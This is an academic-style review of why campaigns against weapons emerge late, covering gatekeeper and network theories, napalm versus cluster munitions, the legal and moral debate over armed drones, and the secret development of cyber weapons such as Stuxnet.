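Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, think Carpenter overstates the gatekeepers' influence. They studied six campaigns, against landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas, and autonomous weapons. They mapped the links between organisations' websites, interviewed campaigners, and traced individual careers through LinkedIn and Facebook profiles. The same few organisations and people kept reappearing, often leading campaigns against weapons they had not worked on before.

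Richard Moyes, who had helped shape the strategy against cluster munitions, was already interested in a campaign against autonomous weapons in March 2008, but his organisation wasn't. In 2011 he and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the cluster munitions campaign, founded Article 36, a group named after the treaty clause on weapons reviews. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that he and Moyes had found no organisation where they would be free to work on any weapon that needed attention.

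On this account, campaigns start when experienced campaigners have time, whether or not events have made an issue urgent. The treaty against cluster munitions took effect in August 2010, and a network against explosive weapons in populated areas started in March 2011, although by Carpenter's measure the subject had no salience among disarmament groups in 2009. Campaigners also prefer issues that let them reuse what they know. The campaign against nuclear weapons began in 2007 with slogans such as "Peace Not War". As people from the cluster munitions campaign joined, it adopted their approach of presenting the weapon as a humanitarian crisis and collecting survivors' testimony.

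Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen therefore give a different account of 2011 and 2012. They point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action, because he said that such systems "have not yet been weaponized" and asked his audience to consider how the systems might spare civilians. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign for Human Rights Watch, told them that the subject first appeared in an internal memo in October 2011, which circulated in the office for about a year without much urgency. On 5 March 2012 Article 36 publicly called for a ban, and Human Rights Watch started work on its report soon afterwards. They conclude that Human Rights Watch acted to keep control of the issue. A ban on humanitarian grounds suited its staff, while the regulation that Sharkey's committee favoured would have meant technical arguments about degrees of autonomy.

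The dates fit this version, but they don't rule out Carpenter's. The memo appeared a month after Kellenberger spoke. Article 36 made its call in March, yet no coalition formed until November, when Human Rights Watch was about to publish. If other campaigners had to wait for Human Rights Watch, it was acting much like a gatekeeper, even if a smaller rival's earlier move prompted it to act.

Other campaigns are harder for Carpenter to explain. In 2003 Amnesty International and Oxfam started a campaign for an arms trade treaty without Human Rights Watch, which worried about the American gun lobby. A doctors' organisation launched the campaign against nuclear weapons without either gatekeeper. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also cite landmines, because the ICRC endorsed a ban only in February 1994, sixteen months after the campaign began. But Human Rights Watch was one of that campaign's six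 founders, so the example only half supports their argument.

A bigger limitation is that all six campaigns got started. Professional ties can explain who ran them and when, but a study that includes no rejected weapons can't show why campaigners passed over some. It is also hard to tell from a career history whether someone keeps working on humanitarian bans out of ambition, habit or conviction.

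### Napalm and cluster munitions

In *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, Rosert (2018) compares a successful effort to restrict a weapon with a failed one. When governments began negotiating the CCW in 1978, the weapons they considered restricting included incendiary weapons such as napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to people, and cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. They considered both because they thought them particularly inhumane. Napalm burns through skin to nerves and muscle. Cluster munitions drive fragments deep into the body, and unexploded bomblets maim people long after a war. American forces had used both on a large scale in Vietnam, so neither was obsolete.

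In 1980 the negotiators adopted a protocol on incendiary weapons. It forbids their use against civilians and against military targets inside concentrations of civilians, but does not ban them altogether. The negotiators adopted nothing on cluster munitions, which no treaty banned until 2008.

Rosert explains the difference mainly by salience, which she defines as the amount of attention an issue receives. She analysed coverage in The New York Times and The Guardian from 1 January 1945 to 10 October 1980, along with documents from the ICRC, the UN General Assembly and the CCW negotiations. Every document was coded twice. Napalm was far ahead on every measure:

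| What Rosert counted | Napalm's total as a multiple of cluster munitions' |
|---|---|
| Attention in the newspapers | 7.3 |
| Protests and other mobilising events in the newspapers | 14 |
| Newspaper statements blaming particular users, makers or sellers | 8 |
| Stigmatising statements in the newspapers | 11 |
| Attention in UN General Assembly debates | 20.6 |

The totals alone can't show whether attention caused the protests or the protests caused the attention, so Rosert looked at which came first. During the Korean War, daily UN communiqués mentioned napalm among the weapons in use for a year before newspapers carried any criticism of its users, and for nearly two years before they reported any mobilisation against it. Then an article described in detail what napalm had done to one person. Readers who had seen the word almost every day were shocked to learn what it meant, and letters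 and church statements followed.

Attention to napalm dropped when the Korean War ended but returned quickly during the Vietnam War. From 1967 to 1970, most coverage of napalm was about protests. Cluster munitions never appeared in the newspapers' reports of anti-war demonstrations. They received the most attention in 1978, after Israel used American-supplied ones against civilian targets in Lebanon, but interest faded because no further events followed.

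The coverage also described the two weapons differently. Reports on both used words such as "death", "children" and "destructive", but only those on napalm described a specific kind of injury, burns. Rosert quotes one remark that "people have this thing about being burned to death." Writers and diplomats also mentioned napalm alongside weapons of mass destruction ten times as often as they did cluster munitions, although napalm's effects were not really comparable to those of such weapons.

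Diplomats inherited this imbalance. UN secretaries-general wrote reports about napalm and largely ignored cluster munitions. The ICRC, which had been examining weapons more systematically, put both on the agenda. Seven states led by Sweden at first wanted to ban both, and their efforts briefly reduced the ratio of attention between napalm and cluster munitions from 5.8 to 2.6. In 1976, after other governments resisted, the group gave up on cluster munitions and concentrated on issues where agreement seemed more likely. Only Mexico kept trying to get cluster munitions banned. By the end, one delegate thought a treaty without a protocol on incendiaries would seem to be missing something essential.

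A simple gatekeeper theory does not easily explain this history, because the ICRC took up both weapons and only one got a protocol. The history doesn't fully establish Rosert's theory either. She compares only two weapons, and two English-language newspapers are a narrow sample of world opinion. Once the protests began, they also produced much of the attention that she uses to explain them. She recognises this and does not claim that attention is sufficient or that it matters in every case. But the Korean sequence is persuasive, because newspapers had been using the word napalm for so long before anybody organised against it.

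### How one norm can shelter another weapon

Rosert also suggests that success against one weapon can protect another. The idea builds on Nina Tannenwald's argument that the taboo on nuclear weapons helped make other bombs seem acceptable by comparison. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary from the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK, describes how Rosert applied this idea to cluster munitions. She proposed that the norms against incendiary weapons and landmines had delayed the norm against cluster munitions, and tested this on several thousand documents from 1945 to 2008.

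Shelter of this kind is easy to confuse with a shortage of attention. In the CCW negotiations, delegates were so busy with the details of the napalm proposals that they had no time to revive the proposals they had dropped. But that shortage of time ended with the negotiations. If a norm is sheltering another weapon, the neglect should continue afterwards, because people feel that they have dealt with inhumane weapons and that whatever the treaty left out must be tolerable. Cluster munitions remained without a treaty for another twenty-eight years, which is consistent with shelter, though lack of interest would produce the same gap.

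The ban on landmines had mixed effects on the campaign against cluster munitions. Handicap International suggested banning cluster munitions in 1998, but Human Rights Watch and two groups that worked on landmines at first preferred a moratorium. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Human Rights Watch argued that it was hard to ask for new rules when many countries were not properly applying the existing ones. Yet in 2003 the landmine campaigners formed a coalition against cluster munitions, largely because the weapons caused similar problems. Scholars call it grafting when campaigners win support for a new prohibition by tying it to one that people already accept. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that grafting explains much in general, since the same people used it against small arms, which, unlike landmines, soldiers can aim at a single person.

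### Resemblance as a reason for neglect

Rosert's study contains the most direct evidence that looking ordinary protects a weapon. Newspapers were already mentioning cluster munitions in 1945, earlier than napalm, but nobody criticised their use. She suggests this was partly because, after years of city bombing, cluster munitions "did not stand out as a particular bomb". But she also says the public was numb and wanted the war to end. Napalm was also used heavily that year, and its fire did not prompt a campaign until people read about its effects in Korea.

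Few of the campaigners in these studies say they left a weapon alone because it resembled older ones. They talk about more serious threats, science fiction, and what their organisations can do. Human Rights Watch came closest when it argued early on for applying existing law to cluster munitions before writing more, which is a form of incremental framing. It made that argument while opposing the harm the weapons caused, and dropped it once campaigners it knew well were working on a ban.

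Resemblance to older weapons therefore seems to affect campaigners' choices mostly indirectly. A weapon that injures people the way other bombs do gives reporters little to describe, and nothing that frightens readers as fire does. The effect also depends on which older weapon people have in mind. Cluster munitions were easy to ignore when people saw them as another kind of bomb, and much easier to campaign against when people saw them as something like a landmine. That shift required a ban on landmines and people with experience of winning one, but no change in the design of cluster munitions.

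### An ordinary weapon with distant victims

All these studies predict that a campaign against a weapon will start slowly if the weapon looks ordinary and kills people whom reporters and investigators can't easily reach. On Rosert's account, the campaign needs a steady supply of news, which secret military operations won't provide, and then a description of what the weapon does to its victims. One scandal would probably fade, as the one in 1978 did. An unpopular war might help, since anger at the Vietnam War spread to napalm.

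Carpenter's theory suggests that gatekeepers would have trouble finding victims of armed drones to present and a solution to propose. Lawyers may already have approved the missile, and the aircraft may be much like others, so it isn't obvious what governments should ban. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen would expect little campaigning against drones until experienced campaigners had finished their previous work. Armed drones were first used in 2001, so that could mean waiting until about 2010, when the cluster munitions treaty took effect. Even then, those campaigners would prefer a weapon that suited a total ban.

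The theories differ on what would end the delay. If Rosert is right, organised opposition should grow after detailed and repeated reporting on victims, even without a famous sponsor. If Carpenter is right, the reporting will achieve little until a large organisation adopts the issue. If professional ties matter most, when opposition starts should depend more on the campaigners' schedule than on the number of strikes.

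Rosert's idea of shelter implies that a ban on weapons that choose their own targets could make remotely piloted armed drones easier to defend, because their users could point out that a person still decides whom to kill.

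## The argument over armed drones after they were in use

On 3 November 2002 a CIA crew fired a missile from a Predator at a car in Marib province, Yemen, and killed the six men inside. One was Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, an al Qaeda leader whom American officials blamed for bombing the destroyer USS Cole. Armed Predators had already been flying over Afghanistan for thirteen months, but the United States was openly at war there.

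Objections to the Yemen strike came within days. On 8 November, Chandler (2002), in *Cowards' war in Yemen*, complained that the CIA could not know whether it had killed its target, because it had not been there. A week later Asma Jahangir, an independent expert reporting to UN bodies as special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote to the American secretary of state. In her letter, preserved in the US State Department's *Inquiry from Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary or Arbitrary Executions* (2002), she warned of "an alarming precedent" for governments agreeing to executions on their soil, since Yemen had reportedly approved the strike. She mentioned the drone only to identify where the missile came from, and her objection would have applied equally to a killing by a sniper.

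The US government did not answer until April 2003, by which time Jahangir had called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". In the State Department's *Response to UNHCHR SR Report on Yemen Incident of 3 Nov 2002* (2003), it had "no comment" on what had happened, but argued that al Qaeda was at war with the United States, that the law of war therefore applied, and that Jahangir had no authority over military operations. It said that any other conclusion would let an armed group wage war on a state that could not lawfully fight back. Neither Jahangir nor the government argued about the type of aircraft used.

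Public attention to the strike then mostly faded. Whitaker (2002), in *The US makes a mess*, had already described American action in Yemen as "largely unnoticed" while the world watched Iraq. He called the policy "borrowed from Israel", whose targeted killings the American ambassador had publicly criticised sixteen months earlier. Secrecy doesn't explain the lack of attention very well, because the strike was barely secret. Crimes of War (2002) reported that officials had made the CIA's role perfectly clear, and that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had praised the operation on CNN.

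A better explanation is that there was only one strike to argue about. Human Rights Watch (2013) reported an estimated 81 targeted killing operations in Yemen, one in 2002 and the rest since 2009. In Pakistan, strikes began to increase in 2008 and increased faster under President Obama. Nylen (2021), in *Targeting Drones*, counts 50 strikes under President Bush, most of them late in his last term, and says the number rose sixfold under Obama. (Her footnote puts all of Bush's strikes in Afghanistan, which can't be right, since the 2002 Yemen strike also took place under him.) The Federalist Society quotes Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, calling the programme "the only game in town" for disrupting al Qaeda's leaders.

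Argument followed quickly. In October 2009 Philip Alston, Jahangir's successor, told a UN committee that his concern had "grown dramatically" in recent months, according to UN News' *UN rights expert voices concern over use of unmanned drones* (2009). The administration first publicly defended the legality of the strikes in March 2010, and Alston published a long report that May. In 2012 the Center for Civilians in Conflict and a Columbia Law School clinic published a study of the harm to civilians. In October 2013 Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch together released investigations of strikes in Pakistan and Yemen.

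Sustained public argument began about eight years after the first shot in October 2001, but only one or two years after the expansion of 2008. The two best-known rights groups published these investigations twelve years after the first shot. The eight-year delay suggests that a familiar weapon escaped notice, while the shorter one looks like an ordinary reaction to a growing campaign. Jahangir's warning supports a third reading, that the unanswered killing of 2002 made the later ones easier to order.

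The location of the strikes also mattered. The Air Force used Predators and the larger Reapers in Afghanistan and Iraq throughout these years, but according to Nylen, most of the early protest was about attacks outside recognised battlefields. Although the aircraft and the missile were the same in both places, critics noticed that a government was killing people in countries where it was not openly fighting.

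### "Weapons coming off airplanes"

People in the drone business described armed drones in familiar terms. *Predator Precision Weapons Integration and Testing* (2006), a briefing for the Precision Strike PEO Forum on arming the aircraft, defines "armed" as what it has always been, "Weapons coming off airplanes", now with precision. Two slides later, it lists flights of 30 to 50 hours and explains that the crew "had to come out of the airplane" to make these routine. The weapon was old, but the aircraft could make flights that no crewed aircraft made routinely. People at a weapons forum had little reason to ask whether those flights raised a question that the weapon's familiarity did not settle.

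Harold Koh made the legal version of the argument on 25 March 2010. He was the State Department's legal adviser, and as a law professor he had been a prominent critic of the Bush administration's detention policies. Dworkin (2010), in *Obama Administration Announces Legal Basis for Drone Attacks*, called the speech the administration's first legal defence of its drone policy. Koh (2010), in *The Obama Administration and International Law*, took up four objections:

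- To the charge that a state may not single out an enemy leader, he replied that members of an armed group at war are lawful targets.
- To the objection that pilotless aircraft are unlawful, he replied that targeting rules "do not turn on the type of weapon system used".
- To the complaint that the targets got no legal process, he replied that a state owes them none in an armed conflict or in legitimate self-defence.
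- To the claim that the strikes broke the American ban on assassination, he replied that precise attacks on specific enemy leaders, with lawful weapons, are not assassination.

As a precedent for the first reply, he cited the killing of the Japanese admiral who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. American airmen tracked the admiral's plane and shot it down in 1943. The case is a good precedent for targeting a particular person. But the admiral was a uniformed officer in a war between states, so there was no dispute about whether the killing took place in war or peace. The airmen also had to fly into enemy airspace, and one of them did not return.

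Two months later Alston (2010), the programme's leading critic, agreed with Koh that drones are not prohibited weapons. *Study on targeted killings* says that a missile fired from a drone is "no different from any other commonly used ...", such as a soldier's gun or a helicopter's missile, in a passage reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Alston was more worried that, because drones let a state kill without risking its own people, officials would be tempted to interpret the limits on whom they may kill too loosely.

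Alston also objected that a precise missile hits the right people only if the information about who is in the house is correct, and in Afghanistan he had found that even troops on the ground often got this wrong. He warned that crews working entirely through screens might develop a "Playstation" mentality. He thought that killing someone with a drone outside an armed conflict would almost never be lawful. He wanted the CIA to stop its strikes, and told reporters that they should be left to regular forces with proper oversight, according to Stabroek News' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). In an interview quoted in The Nation's *UN Slams US Drone Killings*, he said "it would cause chaos" if other states claimed the same right to self-defence against anyone they considered a terrorist.

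The view that drones were an incremental change from older weapons was accepted almost at once, but the argument continued. Alston's successor, Heyns (2013), reported in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* broad agreement that drones are not illegal weapons, but a notable lack of agreement on how the law on force applies to them. Ben Emmerson, another UN rapporteur, wrote in a passage the ICRC reproduces that the first question is whether a killing takes place inside an armed conflict. Koh answered that there was a war with al Qaeda, and that it could extend across borders to wherever its members went. Many human rights lawyers thought wars had geographic limits, and this disagreement did not depend on which weapon was used.

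### What outsiders could not check

Koh told his audience that the procedures for choosing targets were "extremely robust", but that there were "obviously limits to what I can say publicly". Outsiders could not check his claim because they did not know the criteria for putting someone on a list, the evidence in any given case, or what the CIA did when it found it had killed the wrong person. Fisher (2010) reported that Alston called the result a "strongly asserted but ill-defined license to kill without accountability".

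Secrecy also made it hard to say which law a strike had to satisfy. According to a United Nations summary of a 2014 expert panel, outsiders cannot determine the applicable legal framework without knowing the circumstances of an attack. A critic could argue that a killing was unlawful if it happened outside an armed conflict, but lack the facts to show that it had.

Even the number of attacks was uncertain. *The US War on Yemen* (2013), a submission to the UN by the rights group Alkarama, gave a much higher count than Human Rights Watch did for nearly the same period.

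| Estimate | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, Yemen | 81 operations; at least 473 dead | Targeted killings by drones, warplanes or cruise missiles, 2002 to 2013 |
| Alkarama, Yemen | 134 to 226 operations | All American air, drone and ship-launched attacks, November 2002 to May 2013 |
| Alston, Pakistan | About 20 to many hundreds of civilians dead | The low figure came from anonymous American officials |
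| Nylen, worldwide | More than 4,700 strikes | Seven countries since 2001 |
| Nylen, worldwide | 7,275 to 10,586 dead, including 737 to 1,551 civilians | Leaves out the air war in Iraq and Syria |

Some of the gaps come from counting different things. Two of the estimates mix drones with other weapons, because families often can't tell what hit their house. The rest come largely from disagreement over who was a civilian. Nylen contrasts the outside totals with an official American figure of 116 civilian deaths. That was the top of a range published by the Director of National Intelligence in 2016, and it covered only strikes from 2009 to 2015 outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Even allowing for those limits, the government and its critics clearly classified some of the same deaths differently.

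Critics therefore spent years establishing basic facts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit news organisation, began a running count of casualties in 2010, and lawyers went to court to get documents. The secrecy also hurt the programme's defenders, because if drones did spare more civilians than other aircraft, officials could have shown it but had decided not to.

### Three complaints and no common demand

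By 2013 Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had both taken up armed drones, which according to gatekeeper theory is what a campaign needs. Yet no campaign like the one against landmines followed. Nylen tried to explain why in her doctoral thesis, which tests the gatekeeper theory of her supervisor, Charli Carpenter. She collected 300 documents, from court filings to protest art, and interviewed 38 people: 15 who lobbied international bodies, 10 who worked on American politics, and 13 at the grassroots, where she did her fieldwork in Pakistan.

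She found that these people disagreed about what was wrong. The large rights groups objected to how governments used drones. "I don't have a problem with the weapon itself," a Human Rights Watch official told her; his problem was with killing people because their names were on a list. These groups asked for disclosure, legal limits and export controls. Some thought drones, properly used, could reduce civilian deaths.

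Smaller peace and religious groups objected to armed drones themselves. Drone Wars UK, which had a staff of three, argued that remote weapons lower the threshold for war and make killing easier, and it wanted a ban. One campaigner complained that people constantly asked how a drone differs from an F-16 fighter, and that too many colleagues were "technology blind". Those who disagreed considered a ban unrealistic, and one analyst said that proposing it to politicians or officers ended the conversation.

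For many of the Pakistani activists, drones were part of a longer history of domination. They talked about colonial rule, discrimination against people in the border regions, families driven from their homes, and a Pakistani state that they suspected of helping the Americans. They distrusted Western organisations that lobbied the governments doing the bombing. Replacing every drone with a crewed jet would have met the peace groups' demand without addressing this complaint.

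The disagreement made it hard for the groups to act together. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, a communications specialist tried to get them to issue a joint statement. More than a month later they were still arguing about whether to call the strike illegal. The European Forum on Armed Drones, which its coordinators don't call a campaign, kept 29 organisations together only by avoiding the question. It asks governments to set clear policies, ensure transparency and accountability, control exports and avoid complicity in unlawful strikes.

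Nylen argues that vetting runs in both directions. Large organisations choose which issues to adopt, and small ones choose whether to support the large ones' version. When the small ones refuse, nobody can speak for everyone. Her interviews show this happening, but they come from a single network, and she found her interviewees mostly through one another. The campaign against autonomous weapons also started with quarrels over language and got past them, as she acknowledges, so quarrels alone can't be the cause. It may matter more that that campaign had an object to ban. Drone campaigners whose real target was a policy of killing suspects abroad had no equivalent, and the UN's own experts had already conceded that the missiles drones carried were ordinary weapons.

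In one of her interviews, a disarmament activist told her that asking for a ban was no longer politically possible "because the technologies have become too normalized". This is one person's judgement, given in October 2017, sixteen years after the first strike. But it is much better evidence of the disadvantage of starting late than the dates alone, because a campaigner is citing the weapon's record of use to explain a choice of demand.

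### A duty to use drones, or no right to kill with them

Philosophers joined the debate at about the same time as the lawyers. In "Moral Predators" (2010), the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces are sometimes obliged to use drones. He starts from the principle that it is wrong to order someone to take a lethal risk that does nothing to help achieve a worthwhile aim. An officer who has a bomb-disposal robot but sends a sergeant to cut the wires by hand wrongs the sergeant. If a drone can do what a crewed aircraft does, an officer who sends the crewed aircraft wrongs the pilot in the same way.

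The argument applies only when the attack is justified and the drone is at least as good at sparing civilians as a crewed aircraft. If removing the crew made it harder to tell fighters from civilians, there would be no duty to use the drone. Strawser also saw nothing unfair in a one-sided fight, because someone fighting for a just cause owes the enemy no more of a sporting chance than a police officer owes a gunman.

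The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou rejected the whole approach in *A Theory of the Drone*, published in French in 2013. He reasoned that killing is normally a crime, but war suspends that rule for soldiers on both sides, and this is tolerable because each side risks being killed by the other. A drone crew in Nevada faces no such risk from its targets. On his account, the fight has then become a hunt, so the right to kill in combat no longer applies and the killing is closer to an execution.

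An obvious objection to Chamayou is that war has always included killing from safety. Snipers, submarines and long-range guns strike people who can't strike back, and soldiers may lawfully kill an enemy who is asleep. Chamayou can answer that those advantages are local and temporary, since the sniper is somewhere on the battlefield and someone may find him. That helps, but it makes the difference one of degree, and he needs to say how little risk is too little for the killing to count as war. A deeper disagreement is over why soldiers may kill at all. If the reason is the threat the enemy poses, and not the risk the soldiers run themselves, then removing that risk doesn't affect their right to kill.

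Strawser asks which aircraft to send once an attack is justified, while Chamayou questions whether it is justified at all. Someone could accept that no pilot should die needlessly and still deny that the strike on al-Harithi was an act of war. If it wasn't, the standard for police would apply, which permits killing only to stop an imminent threat to life. Alston reached nearly the same conclusion on legal grounds, based on where the strikes happened rather than on the pilots' safety.

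### Testing "nothing new"

Whether the armed drone was just another aircraft depends on which of its features one considers. Persistence is arguably the newest. A drone, or several in rotation, can follow one man for weeks, so its operators can learn his routine and identify his friends. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) shows that much of the work is surveillance. Before 2014, Air Force Predators and Reapers released fewer than four weapons per hundred missions. Between 2011 and early 2017, they carried out surveillance or other combat operations on 127,390 targets.

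Even this has a precedent. Holland Michel opens with a German soldier at Verdun in 1916 who described an enemy flyer pursuing the lone walker while French shells followed his path. But that soldier was at the front, whereas armed drones affected people at home in ways that a fast jet passing overhead doesn't. According to the United Nations summary, families kept children out of school, communities avoided gathering for religious events, and bystanders hesitated to help the wounded in case a second missile was coming.

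Watching a target for a long time doesn't guarantee understanding it. In September 2016, American Reaper drones circled a Syrian base for two days, and analysts mistook the Syrian soldiers there for Islamic State fighters. Jets then killed more than 60 of the soldiers. Holland Michel argues that a persistent video feed can give its users false confidence, so it can cause new errors as well as provide knowledge.

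Attackers could strike with little risk to themselves long before they had armed drones. Cruise missiles have no crew, and NATO lost nobody in combat during its air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. But a cruise missile can't wait for a man to move away from his family, and a crewed aircraft that waits puts its crew in danger. A drone can wait without endangering a crew, though there is little point in sending one against strong air defences, because it would probably be shot down before it arrived.

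Distance alone seems the weakest reason to treat armed drones as new. Artillery crews have killed people they could not see for more than a century, and missile officers sat in bunkers for decades ready to kill millions. Drone crews are farther away than a bomber's crew but see far more. Alston's "Playstation" worry was about what might happen, and he offered no measurements. He made a stronger point about information. A team thousands of miles away may know even less about local customs than troops in the village, and a clear picture of men with rifles doesn't show whether they are going to a battle or a wedding.

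Article 36's *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017) concedes that it is hard to find a principled difference between a missile fired from an F-16 and one fired from a drone. It suggests that few people would have asked questions if governments had used drones only in isolated cases. That fits the history from 2002 to 2009 fairly well. It also explains why people who compared the weapons one shot at a time kept concluding that drones were nothing new, even though critics were objecting to a campaign that went on for years.

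### Whether drones make force easier to support

Article 36 (2018) argues that drones let leaders attack without the political risk of endangering their own soldiers, and Heyns made a similar argument to the UN. This is the most important claim against drones, but it is among the least tested, and neither source measures the effect.

In March 2013 Gallup found that 65 per cent of Americans supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists in other countries. Support fell to 41 per cent when the suspects were American citizens living abroad. The weapon was the same in both questions, so the 24-point drop came from the change of target. Support was also largely confined to the United States. In 39 of the 44 countries Pew surveyed in 2014, more people opposed the strikes than approved of them.

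Such polls can't show that the drone itself made force more popular, because they don't measure the same people's support for the same attack by other means. Nylen notes that American survey questions about drones also often misstate the law, which nudges respondents towards the government's position. Scholars dispute polls showing strong Pakistani opposition to drone strikes, and some argue that support was highest in the areas under attack.

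An experiment can do better by describing the same mission to everyone and varying only who or what carries it out. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran such studies on Americans for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They concluded that drones affect support, but in more qualified ways than the critics' argument implies. The choice of comparison matters a great deal, because a drone attack may look much more attractive than sending infantry but hardly different from sending a jet, and a president who wants to avoid casualties usually has a jet available.

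The evidence from how armed forces use drones is mixed. Holland Michel cites field research by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that acquiring armed drones measurably affected how states used air power in three of seven Middle Eastern countries. Several officials there said the main motive for buying them was prestige. British Reapers fired on about 16 per cent of their missions over Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, compared with 43 per cent for crewed jets. This suggests that drone operators are not trigger-happy, but it is weak evidence on whether drones lower the threshold for war, because the decision to fight there came before these missions. Having drones may still be the reason a government operates over a country at all, even if they rarely fire.

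The clearest sign that the safety of a country's own forces changes what its leaders can do comes from Koh. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In June 2011, when the bombing of Libya had passed that limit, Koh told the Senate that the operation did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces had suffered no casualties and faced little danger of any. The campaign used crewed jets as well as Predators, so his argument was about safety and not specifically about drones. Koh had said a year earlier that the rules of targeting do not depend on the weapon, but he was now arguing that the limits on going to war depend partly on how much danger American forces face.

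## Cyber weapons: secret tools placed under existing law

Days before Barack Obama took office in January 2009, President Bush urged him to preserve two secret programmes. One was the drone campaign in Pakistan. The other, code-named Olympic Games, used software to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Obama expanded both. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article that D'Ascanio (2015) reprinted as a case for law students, Obama knew that each cyberattack took the United States into new territory, as earlier presidents had done with atomic weapons, long-range missiles and drones.

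The article appeared in June 2012. That September, the State Department's legal adviser told an audience of government lawyers that existing international law covered operations in cyberspace. The adviser's public statement and Obama's private one could both be right, since an old rule may cover a new kind of attack.

### Spying, sabotage and jamming

An armed drone looks like an aeroplane, whereas software doesn't look like any earlier weapon. Officials could therefore choose among several precedents, mainly espionage, sabotage and electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar.

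Cyberattack is technically closest to espionage. *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack* (Owens, Dam and Lin, 2009) distinguishes cyberattack, which damages or disrupts a system, from cyberexploitation, which collects information from it. Both require a flaw in the target, a way to reach it, and a "payload", the code that carries out the operation once inside. Only the payload differs, so a government that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder intends to collect information or to damage or disrupt the system.

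*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study by a German specialist in industrial control systems, traces the operation against Natanz to earlier attempts at sabotage by slipping Iran doctored mechanical and electrical parts. Military officers could also compare cyberattack to electronic warfare. *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare* (Dipert, 2010) notes that General Keith Alexander, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA) and later Cyber Command as well, did so in 2007.

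In the United States, each precedent put different people in charge and informed different people:

| Precedent | Who normally has authority | Who is normally told |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Intelligence agencies, chiefly the NSA | The intelligence committees of Congress |
| Sabotage, as covert action | The president, usually acting through the CIA | The same committees, or in exceptional cases only a few congressional leaders |
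| Electronic warfare | Military commanders | Military planners and the armed services committees |

None of these arrangements included the public. Espionage and covert sabotage are meant to be secret, and people don't generally expect a national debate before an air force jams a radar. The Air Force's legal reviews of cyber capabilities were no substitute for public debate because they took place inside the service.

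Olympic Games drew on more than one precedent. General James Cartwright, whose Strategic Command was responsible for military cyberattack, joined intelligence officials in proposing it to Bush. The NSA and an Israeli unit wrote the code. The program's managers tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, and divided the work among several Energy Department laboratories so that even trusted staff would not work out its purpose.

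### The 2009 study

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, set up a committee on "offensive information warfare" that first met in July 2006. The committee worked without classified information and published its study in 2009. The Olympic Games operation also began in 2006, so the committee spent three years discussing in the abstract a kind of operation that the government was preparing and then carrying out.

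Owens and colleagues found that public discussion dealt almost entirely with defending American computers and rarely with attacking anyone else's. They found many articles on cyberattack in military journals from the late 1990s and early 2000s, but little or nothing after about 2003. In a summary of the study, they called the policy and legal framework "ill-formed, undeveloped, and highly uncertain". They partly blamed secrecy for this, because it had impeded public debate, outside research and congressional oversight, and had made officials more likely to set policy with narrow or short-term interests in mind.

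They compared the situation with nuclear policy fifty years earlier, when, they said, there had been little public debate until the strategist Herman Kahn wrote openly about fighting a nuclear war. This understates the earlier debate, because scientists had campaigned about the bomb since 1945. But the comparison is still a problem for the view that debate comes late because a weapon seems familiar. Hardly anyone thought a hydrogen bomb was an ordinary bomb, yet secrecy kept much of the planning for its use out of public view.

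The committee wanted the United States to maintain effective cyberattack capabilities, hold a broad unclassified debate about them, and give senior officials and congressional leaders a periodic account of attacks carried out. It took an incremental approach to the law, under which governments should treat a cyberattack like a bombing if it had the effects of a bombing, and like economic sanctions or spying if it had the effects of those. It admitted that some attacks would be hard to fit into this scheme. The committee thought existing law was a reasonable starting point and still asked for a public debate, so applying existing law to a new weapon doesn't have to prevent one.

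### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

Security researchers later named the Natanz software Stuxnet. The plant relied on the IR-1, an obsolete centrifuge that often broke. Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they failed and by installing a protection system. When a machine began to vibrate, valves closed around it so the others could keep running. If so many valves closed that gas pressure rose, an exhaust valve released the excess gas.

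Langner's reconstruction shows how the attackers turned this system against the plant. Somebody submitted a sample of the first known version to an antivirus website in 2007, but nobody there understood what it was. It worked in this order:

1. The software infected the controllers that operated the valves, each responsible for up to 984 centrifuges, and waited for a specific combination of conditions in the plant.
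2. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.
3. It closed valves at both ends of a group of centrifuges. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out.
4. It kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors.
5. It ended the attack before the damage became catastrophic.

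The extra pressure strained the spinning rotors, so they would tend to break early, though not necessarily during the attack. The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure keep climbing, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives and, by hiding the cause, make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. One of the operation's architects told the New York Times much the same.

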